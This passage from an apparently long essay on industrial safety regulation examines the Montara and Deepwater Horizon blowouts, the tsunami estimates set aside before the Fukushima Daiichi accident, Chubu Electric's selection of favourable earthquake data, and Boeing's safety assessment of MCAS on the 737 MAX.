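All 69 people on the rig and platform got off safely. The flow continued for more than ten weeks because the company had to drill a second well to reach H1 about 2.6 kilometres below the seabed. The target was a pipe 244 millimetres wide, and hitting it took five attempts. Patches of oil may have affected an area of up to 90,000 square kilometres at various times.

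### Two regulators and one well

The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) regulated safety cases. It had accepted one for the West Atlas in August 2007 and had since inspected the rig four times without finding anything relevant. It had not inspected the Montara platform, which had no living quarters and was not yet producing oil.

The Northern Territory's Department of Resources regulated the well itself on behalf of the federal minister. The company had to send the department a Well Operations Management Plan showing how it would manage the well's risks, much as a safety case does for a rig.

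A written agreement between the two regulators made the department responsible for well plans and NOPSA responsible for safety cases. It also said that NOPSA would review safety issues involving well integrity and well control. In practice, both treated the well as the department's business, and NOPSA did not examine well integrity at Montara or any other field. Borthwick thought this reasonable, given how the two had divided the work, but he noted that a badly sealed well is one of the greatest dangers to people on an offshore installation. The safety of the rig's crew therefore depended on a claim about the well that NOPSA had left to the department.

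The department barely checked that claim. The company's plan was required to show how it would manage risks, and it met this requirement by citing the company's own construction standards. Dominic Marozzi, the only official there with the expertise to assess such documents, admitted he had not checked the company's applications against those standards. The director who signed the approvals lacked the technical knowledge to question him.

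In March 2009 the department took 30 minutes to give preliminary approval to use caps on H1 instead of a cement plug. A month earlier, Marozzi had heard for the first time of anyone relying on such caps as the only backup barrier. In July the department approved a drilling programme that would leave H1 open with a single barrier for at least 36 hours. Borthwick called the department's assessments a "tick and flick" exercise. More than six months after the blowout, Marozzi had not worked out what caused it, although the department had the drilling report on the cement and knew that both caps had been off.

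The trouble was partly a lack of money, as in a typical year the territory received about A$2.2 million in fees from the offshore industry but budgeted only about A$0.9 million for regulating it. There was also regulatory capture, or something close to it. The same authorities promoted oil development and regulated the wells, and Borthwick found that the department's relationship with the company had become "far too comfortable".

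### Whether the old rules would have worked better

Until 2004, Australian regulators had a detailed list of minimum standards for wells. Companies had to get a satisfactory pressure test of the cement before completing a well, report any suspicion of faulty cementing, and use cement plugs rather than devices such as caps when suspending a well. The government replaced this list with the goal of "good oilfield practice" and left each company to propose how to achieve it. The old rules had covered three of the things that went wrong on H1, and this is the best argument from Montara against letting operators write their own safety arguments.

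Borthwick nevertheless wanted to keep the newer approach, because detailed rules can discourage better methods and encourage box-ticking. He proposed adding a short list of minimum requirements, above all that a well should have at least two tested barriers whenever it is not producing. An operator who wanted to depart from these requirements would have to convince the regulator that the alternative was at least as safe.

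He also had evidence that the people applying the rules mattered as much as the rules. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia, who worked under the same federal law, told him they would probably have refused the July drilling programme. They had the benefit of hindsight, but Western Australia's regulator could point to specific passages in the application that would have worried it, and Marozzi agreed that he should not have recommended approval.

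The company still bears the main responsibility. Borthwick found that the blowout would probably not have happened if the company had followed its own standards and the approvals it had been given. It also did not tell the department that it was removing the last cap.

### One regulator for wells and rigs

Borthwick recommended that a single independent regulator oversee safety, wells and environmental plans, and that promoting the industry be left to government departments. Ministers accepted 92 of his 105 recommendations, noted ten and rejected three (Australian Government, 2022). On 1 January 2012, NOPSA became the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The change added environmental management and day-to-day operations to its powers in federal waters (Australian Government, 2019).

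Elmer Danenberger, a retired US offshore regulator, doubted that the government's acceptance of a recommendation always meant much. On his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), he pointed out that it had accepted some recommendations by calling them existing industry practice, although Borthwick had complained that companies applied that practice inconsistently. The minister, Martin Ferguson, said in a statement carried by Scoop that the regime was good and that the operator and the regulator had failed to follow it. That is fair about the law as written, but a regime also includes its enforcement, which was left to a single overworked official.

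### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

BP was drilling the Macondo well from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig it had hired from Transocean. On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it for later production, and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom would hold.

The Deepwater Horizon crew ran a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and checking whether anything flows in. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. In the drill pipe it rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was supposedly pressing on the fluid below. They then tested a second pipe, the kill line, and saw no flow. Both pipes led into the same well, so sound cement should have kept the pressure at zero in both. The crew accepted the kill line reading and counted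 the test as a pass.

They then replaced the heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* found that oil and gas entered the well undetected, and that the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, did not seal it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that 17 people were injured, in addition to the 11 killed.

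Nobody had tested the cement at Montara. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had a test result showing that the cement leaked, but they found a harmless explanation for it. NASA had done the same when O-ring erosion exceeded the maximum Thiokol had calculated.

Transocean had studied the rig's hazards even though US law did not require a safety case. Its *Major Accident Hazard Risk Assessment Deepwater Horizon* (2004) made 27 recommendations. Nine concerned hazards that the team had ranked as medium risk, 14 concerned low-risk hazards, and four were unranked. None concerned a high-risk hazard. So the team either did not rank a blowout as a high risk or did not recommend further action on it. This could have been an honest result, because a catastrophic but very unlikely hazard can rank as medium. Even so, the document gave managers no urgent reason to re-examine how crews tested cement.

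The Chemical Safety Board's investigators later listed hazard assessment at BP and Transocean among the weaknesses behind the accident, according to the Insurance Journal (2012). They also found that the companies and the regulator had focused on measures of personal safety, such as injury rates. A low injury rate does not mean that the risk of a blowout is low.

### The argument over importing safety cases

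President Obama's commission on the spill recommended that the US change its system to a "risk-based performance approach" for each facility, similar to the North Sea's, as quoted in Andrew Hopkins's *Explaining "Safety Case"*. The commission's report, excerpted in Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, stressed that such a system shifts the burden of demonstrating safety to the operator. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, did not think Macondo was a freak event. He told Offshore Engineer, in *Safety case may be in store for US*, that companies had lost control of wells in the Gulf 79 times in ten years.

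The Chemical Safety Board also favoured a system of this kind, and Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, wrote papers for the debate. One dealt with a peculiarly American obstacle, a presidential order of January 2011 that told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Hopkins argued that offshore safety cases could pass this test. To use invented figures, a regime that costs $500 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $50 billion blowout a century, but nobody has enough data to say whether it would.

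The law professor Rena Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, argued that the US should not adopt the British system. She objected first to its secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a worker representative could read a whole safety case, whereas Americans can read the permits that limit a factory's pollution. This is a strong objection, since outsiders cannot find mistakes in a document they never see. But it is an objection to how Britain uses safety cases, and another government could require them and publish them.

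She also thought the British accepted too much risk. Their guidance set the most risk a worker should face at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. It valued a life at £1 million, or about $1.6 million, while the US Environmental Protection Agency used $8.8 million. Her case is weaker here, because the 1 in 1,000 figure is an outer limit, and an operator below it must still reduce the risk until it is ALARP. She herself notes that the guidance generally called for multiplying the value of a life by six to work out what an operator should spend, which gives about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

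Her argument about enforcement has held up best. The US had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities in the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) put the ratio at one inspector to 56 installations, compared with one to three in Britain. A shortage of inspectors weakens any system, but it matters more with safety cases, because judging an argument takes more time and skill than working through a checklist. Montara had just shown the risk of leaving that judgement to one official.

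Even the better-staffed British regulator had found serious neglect. Steinzor cites its inspection of 100 installations, which rated the physical condition of more than half as "poor". Systems for keeping gas out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. An accepted safety case therefore does not ensure that equipment is maintained. But the British regulator did find the faults and publish them, which the Northern Territory never did.

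Finally, Steinzor doubted that companies could be trusted to write honest safety cases, and pointed out that BP had worked under the British system for years. BP's documents were no better under the Gulf rules. Its spill plan for the Gulf discussed the effects on walruses, which do not live there, and listed a dead man among the experts to call. Steinzor wanted regulators to require the best available safety equipment and impose heavy civil and criminal penalties. Penalties would give managers a reason to care about safety, but they do little to correct a crew that sincerely believes a test has passed.

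In *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*, the Center for Progressive Reform, of which she was president, criticised the commission for endorsing safety cases. The Center wanted better-funded regulators in an agency with a tradition of enforcement.

### What the US adopted

In October 2010 the Interior Department took a narrower approach, requiring offshore operators to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a programme for finding and controlling hazards. Jacqueline Weaver writes in *The Role of the Regulator* (2014) that SEMS mimics many principles of North Sea safety cases. The main difference is that an operator must have the programme and arrange audits of it, but does not have to persuade a regulator to accept a safety argument before drilling.

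SEMS drew on an industry standard, API 75. The Chemical Safety Board wanted that standard to focus on preventing major accidents and to cover the duties of company boards, according to *Macondo Blowout and Explosion*. Industrial Safety & Hygiene News (2016) reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf. The Interior Department issued a separate rule on well control in 2016, relaxed it in 2019 and tightened parts of it in 2023. None of these changes introduced a safety case.

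### What one accident under each system can show

The two accidents do not show whether offshore drilling was safer in Australia or the United States. Ferguson said that Montara was the first major loss of well control in 25 years of Australian offshore operations. If the underlying rate had been constant, one event in 25 years would be statistically compatible with anything from one every thousand years to one every four and a half. The American rate is similarly uncertain, and comparing the two is harder because companies in the Gulf worked on far more installations. The difference in deaths does not settle the question either, because the gas at Montara did not catch fire until long after the crew had left.

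The accidents are more useful as evidence of how each system can break down. The Montara blowout happened under a safety case regime, so such a regime is not enough to prevent one. The accident doesn't show that writing a safety case made the well more dangerous, because the argument that failed was in the well plan, which the regulator should have challenged but hardly read. Macondo shows that a company with long experience of safety cases in one country can run a dangerous operation in another, though it cannot show that a US safety case would have changed what the crew did on the evening of the blowout.

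Danenberger, who knew the American system from the inside, thought the engineering was much worse at Montara than at Macondo, the Deepwater Horizon's well. He called Macondo "a model operation" by comparison on Bud's Offshore Energy (2011), because PTTEP had left its well for months with only flawed cement and a corrosion cap. Borthwick's rule of two tested barriers would have stopped the work on H1, where nobody had properly tested any barrier. The rule would have helped less on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew believed the cement had passed its test and had a blowout preventer above it. They would have counted two barriers and carried on. Someone needed to insist on an explanation for the different readings from two pipes into the same well.

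## Fukushima Daiichi and the tsunami estimate that was set aside

The designers of a nuclear plant choose the worst earthquake, flood or equipment failure that it must withstand, and these events form its "design basis". On 11 March 2011, a tsunami far beyond the design basis flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Three years earlier, TEPCO had obtained a calculation showing that a tsunami about as high could reach the site.

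TEPCO had no document called a safety case, but its licence, the "Establishment Permit", served as one for flooding because it relied on a claim about the highest tsunami the site would face.

### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

The original tsunami estimate came from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960 and reached 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres south of the site. The natural ground at Fukushima Daiichi was 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it and built the first four reactors at 10 metres. According to a technical volume of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO probably did this mainly because cooling water is cheaper to pump to a lower site.

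The local earthquake records that TEPCO used went back only about 400 years, so the margin of almost seven metres was less generous than it looked. If a huge wave comes once every 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has about a two in three chance of not containing one. Engineers in other countries also used historical records in the 1960s, but they commonly allowed for an earthquake stronger than any on record, as close to the site as possible. TEPCO made no such allowance for the first two reactors.

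| Year | Highest wave | Where the figure came from | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The 1960 tsunami at Onahama | Put the seawater pumps at 4 m and the reactors at 10 m or higher |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pumps and did some waterproofing |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | A government research body's earthquake model | Asked for further study |
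| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Raised pump motors |
| 2011 | 14–15 m | The actual tsunami | |

The 2002 and 2009 figures agree closely, but they don't confirm each other, because both used the civil engineers' method, which required a fixed list of earthquake sources. The list had none in the part of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, because no one had recorded a large earthquake there. Better seabed data could refine the estimate, but the method still left out any large tsunami that started there.

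The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had proposed a different model in 2002. It allowed for a large earthquake off Fukushima even though the historical record contained none. When TEPCO's engineers applied this model with an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, they calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

### What TEPCO did with the 2008 figure

The calculation was part of a safety re-check that followed new national guidelines in 2006. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake model. TEPCO would keep using the society's existing method until the society reported back.

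Asking for a review was defensible because specialists disagreed about the model. But TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant from the larger wave while it waited. In 2009 it raised its pump motors to suit the 6.1-metre estimate. According to the IAEA director general's summary in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, it took no other steps against flooding at that time, such as protecting the emergency diesel generators. The society was still working on its review when the tsunami hit.

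TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that both organisations had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The dispute was therefore only about how likely such a wave was. As with the Shuttle's O-rings, the default was to keep operating while people argued.

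### How the flood cut off cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi, cooling depended mostly on electricity. The earthquake cut the plant's connections to the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed.

The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls stopped it. The second came ten minutes after that and went over them. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, then flooded the buildings that housed the generators and their electrical equipment. Two air-cooled generators did not need the pumps and seemed undamaged, but their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept working, and it saved Units 5 and 6.

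The reactors also had batteries designed to last eight hours. Water disabled those in Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 lost their readings of water level and pressure. Just before the wave, operators had followed their procedures and paused Unit 1's cooling system to stop the reactor from cooling too fast. They could not restart the system. In Units 2 and 3, steam-driven pumps kept running for a while, but the fuel in Unit 3 began to melt about 43 hours after the tsunami, and the fuel in Unit 2 after about 76 hours.

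A single flood disabled the plant's several layers of protection at once. TEPCO had not considered this possibility in its risk assessments, although in 1991 a corroded pipe had leaked water into the room housing Unit 1's emergency power system.

Engineers call this a "cliff edge" because a flood slightly higher than a plant can withstand may do far more damage than one slightly lower. Plants tolerate shaking beyond their design level better. The peak acceleration at Unit 5 was more than twice the original design figure, yet the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment, because Japanese designers had allowed large margins for earthquakes. The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, but the IAEA later rejected this, relying partly on TEPCO's own analysis. The IAEA's evidence about the generators is stronger, since recorded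 data show that they failed immediately after the seawater pumps did.

### Capture or complacency

The National Diet's commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, told operators they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. It also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules because they might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits.

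The IAEA put more weight on sincere belief. It found that people widely assumed Japanese plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. Like the people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway", they had little reason to look for evidence that it was wrong.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Belief alone doesn't explain why a regulator would ask companies to justify a decision it had already made. The accident cost TEPCO far more than waterproofing would have, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the company's behaviour well.

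The IAEA's record in Japan shows how hard regulatory capture is to see from outside. In 2007 its review team told Japan that it lacked legal requirements for accidents beyond the design basis, and Japan did little in response. The team also concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency it was attached to, but five years later the Diet's commission called the regulators' independence "a mockery".

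Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, went further and traced the disaster to Japanese culture, including "our reluctance to question authority". His explanation is less convincing, because another Japanese company under the same regulator had built a plant that survived.

### Onagawa and the other plants on the coast

The Onagawa plant, owned by Tohoku Electric Power, is about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) compare the plants that the tsunami hit:

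| Plant | Estimate before 2011 | Wave in 2011 | Main ground level | Grid lines lost | Diesel generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10–13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Their wave height for Fukushima Daiichi is slightly lower than the IAEA's 14–15 metres, which is the height the water reached on land.

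In 1970, Onagawa's owners estimated that a tsunami would reach only two to three metres, no higher than TEPCO's estimate, but they built the plant almost 12 metres above that level. Later estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, and the ground was still high enough, so the large margin had protected the plant against an error that nobody knew about when it was built.

The comparison is a little unfair to TEPCO. The coast near Onagawa has V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and historical waves in the wider region had reached about 38 metres, so Onagawa's designers had more obvious reasons to be careful. Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant, flooded and lost most of its generators but also shut down safely, helped by one grid line that still worked.

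### Whether TEPCO should have acted

TEPCO's defenders argue that the 2008 estimate looks authoritative only because the tsunami happened. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. The model assumed magnitude 8.3, and the real earthquake released about 11 times as much energy, so the calculation got the height right partly by coincidence.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu reply that warnings had existed for decades. A 1974 catalogue, citing 19 earlier studies, listed a tsunami near Sendai in 869 among the strongest in the region. They also point out that research after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had changed what scientists thought possible where tectonic plates meet.

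Japanese courts have disagreed about the warning and about what should have been done in response. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so it would probably have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought the government should also have required watertight buildings, which could have prevented the accident.

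A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit. It found that the estimate was reliable enough to require action and that waterproofing could have averted the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025 because it did not think the executives had enough reason to foresee such a tsunami. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives, including Muto, on charges of criminal negligence.

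The majority's argument about the seawall is reasonable, but it depends on TEPCO choosing only a wall. The company had already used some waterproofing after the 2002 estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, concluded that the plant would have survived if TEPCO had upgraded it using state-of-the-art safety methods. Nobody can test this, but keeping water away from some switchgear and batteries was a smaller task than keeping the sea off the whole site.

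The courts were also deciding whether people had broken a legal duty, whereas an operator has to decide what to do about a risk that may not be real. To use invented figures, if TEPCO's managers had given the new model only a one in ten chance of being right, and the model implied such a wave every 500 years on average, the annual risk from this source alone would have been 1 in 5,000. The IAEA says that plants should typically allow for events that recur about once in 10,000 years. The managers could therefore have thought the model was probably wrong and still had good reason to protect the generators.

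### Chosen earthquake data at Hamaoka

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and brought in stricter rules in 2013. Chubu Electric Power then applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, which stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake. In January 2026 the company admitted that it might have deliberately chosen favourable earthquake data.

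A committee of outside lawyers confirmed this in September. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu had told the regulator that it simulated 20 earthquakes and used the one closest to the average. Its staff had actually picked the simulation they wanted first, then chosen 19 others that made it look average. As an invented example, suppose honest simulations average 1,000 units of shaking. An engineer who wants 850 can run many simulations, keep 19 that average about 850 and discard the rest. A reviewer who sees only the final 20 will find no error in the arithmetic.

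The lawyers found improper conduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. They could not judge the other 17 because records were missing, according to a Chinese-language report by Zhang (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairperson resigned. On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the regulator's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, with a penalty expected by the end of the year.

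Nobody was hurt, because Hamaoka had been shut since 2011. TEPCO's managers had set aside an alarming tsunami estimate from their own engineers, whereas Chubu's staff made sure that the regulator never saw an alarming figure. Making the regulator independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power does not solve this problem unless its reviewers also see the discarded simulations or run their own.

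## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety assessment by the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, one sensor gave a false reading, and software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered this hazard and rated it as one pilots could handle. Its own employees did much of the checking for the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under an arrangement called delegated certification.

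Boeing wrote system safety assessments for the aircraft's certification file but did not write a safety case. The assessments examine what happens when part of a system fails.

### One sensor and two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. If the nose rises too far, the wing can stall, which means it loses lift. FAA rules require an aircraft to handle predictably as it approaches a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail.

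The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again.

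On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the electric power to the stabilizer, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The crew landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention the cutout switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, but the first officer then took over and made corrections that were too small, so the tilt built up until neither pilot could hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

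On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew partly corrected the stabilizer's nose-down tilt and then cut electric power to it, as the FAA had told pilots to do after the first crash. But the hand wheel for moving the stabilizer becomes harder to turn as speed and tilt increase. The flight data suggest that the crew switched the power back on. MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

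Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB, said the crews in the two crashes "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". Some commentators blamed the pilots, and the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash did recover. But that crew had an extra pilot and still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The Ethiopian crew used the main part of the official remedy and still crashed.

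### How the pilot assumption set the rating

In a system safety assessment, engineers first rate how bad a failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the control column, and then use the trim switches to remove the force on it.

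The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, looked into how quickly pilots were expected to respond to a failure. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), FAA guidance often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

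The guidance required test pilots, who know which failure is coming, to wait three seconds before recovering, to allow for slower pilots. Designers then used this deliberate delay to predict how fast an airline pilot would respond to a surprise. JATR found no studies that supported the figures, and traced the three seconds back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

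In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to do so. One test cannot show how often pilots would respond that slowly, but an aircraft has to protect crews who do.

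Whether one sensor was enough depended on the assumption about pilots. Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from failures of these sensors, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying over 17 years, or roughly one every 10 million hours. The table compares this rate with the usual targets. It is simplified, because real ratings also depend on the phase of flight.

| What the pilots do | Rating | How often the failure may happen | Is one sensor enough? |
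|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the tilt within seconds | Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours | Yes, by a factor of about 100 |
| Recognise the problem late and struggle | Hazardous | Once in 10 million | Borderline |
| Fail to recover | Catastrophic | Once in a billion | No, by a factor of about 100 |

A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because designers following FAA guidance assume that any one part can fail, however reliable it is. Boeing would have had to make MCAS compare the two sensors and turn off when they disagreed. If the sensors failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 trillion hours. They would actually fail together more often than that, because sensors can share a cause of failure, such as ice, but a single bad repair could no longer start the sequence.

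The rating also determined how thoroughly Boeing had to check for mistakes. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that a "major" rating did not require a fault tree or a formal analysis of each way the system could fail. Those methods might have shown that the rating was too low, but Boeing had to use them only if it had already given the system a higher rating.

Boeing rated the failure as hazardous for flight outside the normal range of speeds and angles, but assumed the aircraft would be there only one-thousandth of the time. MCAS could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target of one in 10 million. That is ten times as often as the "major" rating allowed, so the more serious rating set a looser requirement. JATR said that using the one-in-a-thousand figure this way was not standard, because it was for choosing flight tests.

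Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly without simulating a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the failed sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in Boeing's tests faced none of these warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect the crew's response. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to do this for the MAX and require other manufacturers to do it for their own aircraft.

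### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would reach the old limit in just over two seconds and the new one in just over nine, so a slow response now allowed much more movement. The stabilizer could move 4.2 degrees nose-down in total. Seven uncorrected activations would have used up that range at the old limit, but two were more than enough at the new one.

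Boeing did not update the system safety assessment. Its engineers had some reason to consider high speed the critical case, since a given tilt has more effect at high speed. They also thought that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. That made the argument depend even more on the assumption about how pilots would respond.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing retested the hazard. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the redesigned MCAS in a simulator and that the hazard rating had not changed. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing never tested either the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed or repeated activations. Boeing's pilots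 may have tried the new version informally, without testing repeated activations or writing up the results. That would explain most of the disagreement, but not the conflict over whether they tested the full movement.

Several people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In 2015, an employee who made findings for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's trim, an employee in the same role raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but acknowledged that a pilot could end up badly out of trim. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign, later told the House committee that he had not known about the ten-second test,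 that MCAS used one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

The FAA knew even less. Some of its staff had heard about MCAS in briefings, but Boeing left the low-speed extension out of its certification plans and split the description of the system across several documents. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the system.

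### A new aircraft on an old certificate

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer mainly has to show that the parts it changed, and the parts affected by those changes, meet the current rules. The rest of the design can often stay under older rules.

The rule did not require Boeing to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because they were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. A faulty sensor could already cause false warnings on the NG, and on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the horizontal stabilizer. JATR recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate, and that FAA staff had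 no doubt it qualified as a derivative.

There are good reasons to allow derivative designs. Airlines keep equipment whose faults they already understand, and pilots who move between similar cockpits are less likely to confuse them. Boeing used this argument to keep the NG's warning system. The FAA accepted that a newer system, which would have helped pilots prioritize alarms, was impractical and too expensive to install, and it exempted the MAX from some modern requirements for crew alerts.

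The argument assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the NG. That assumption was wrong for airlines such as Air Canada, which bought the MAX as its first 737, and for the first officer of the Ethiopian flight, who had gone straight to the MAX. The FAA had also worried that many small differences might together require more training. Boeing answered that its earlier derivatives had set no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require doing so. The FAA accepted this in January 2016.

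Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and the 737 NG small. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the NG. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on one customer.

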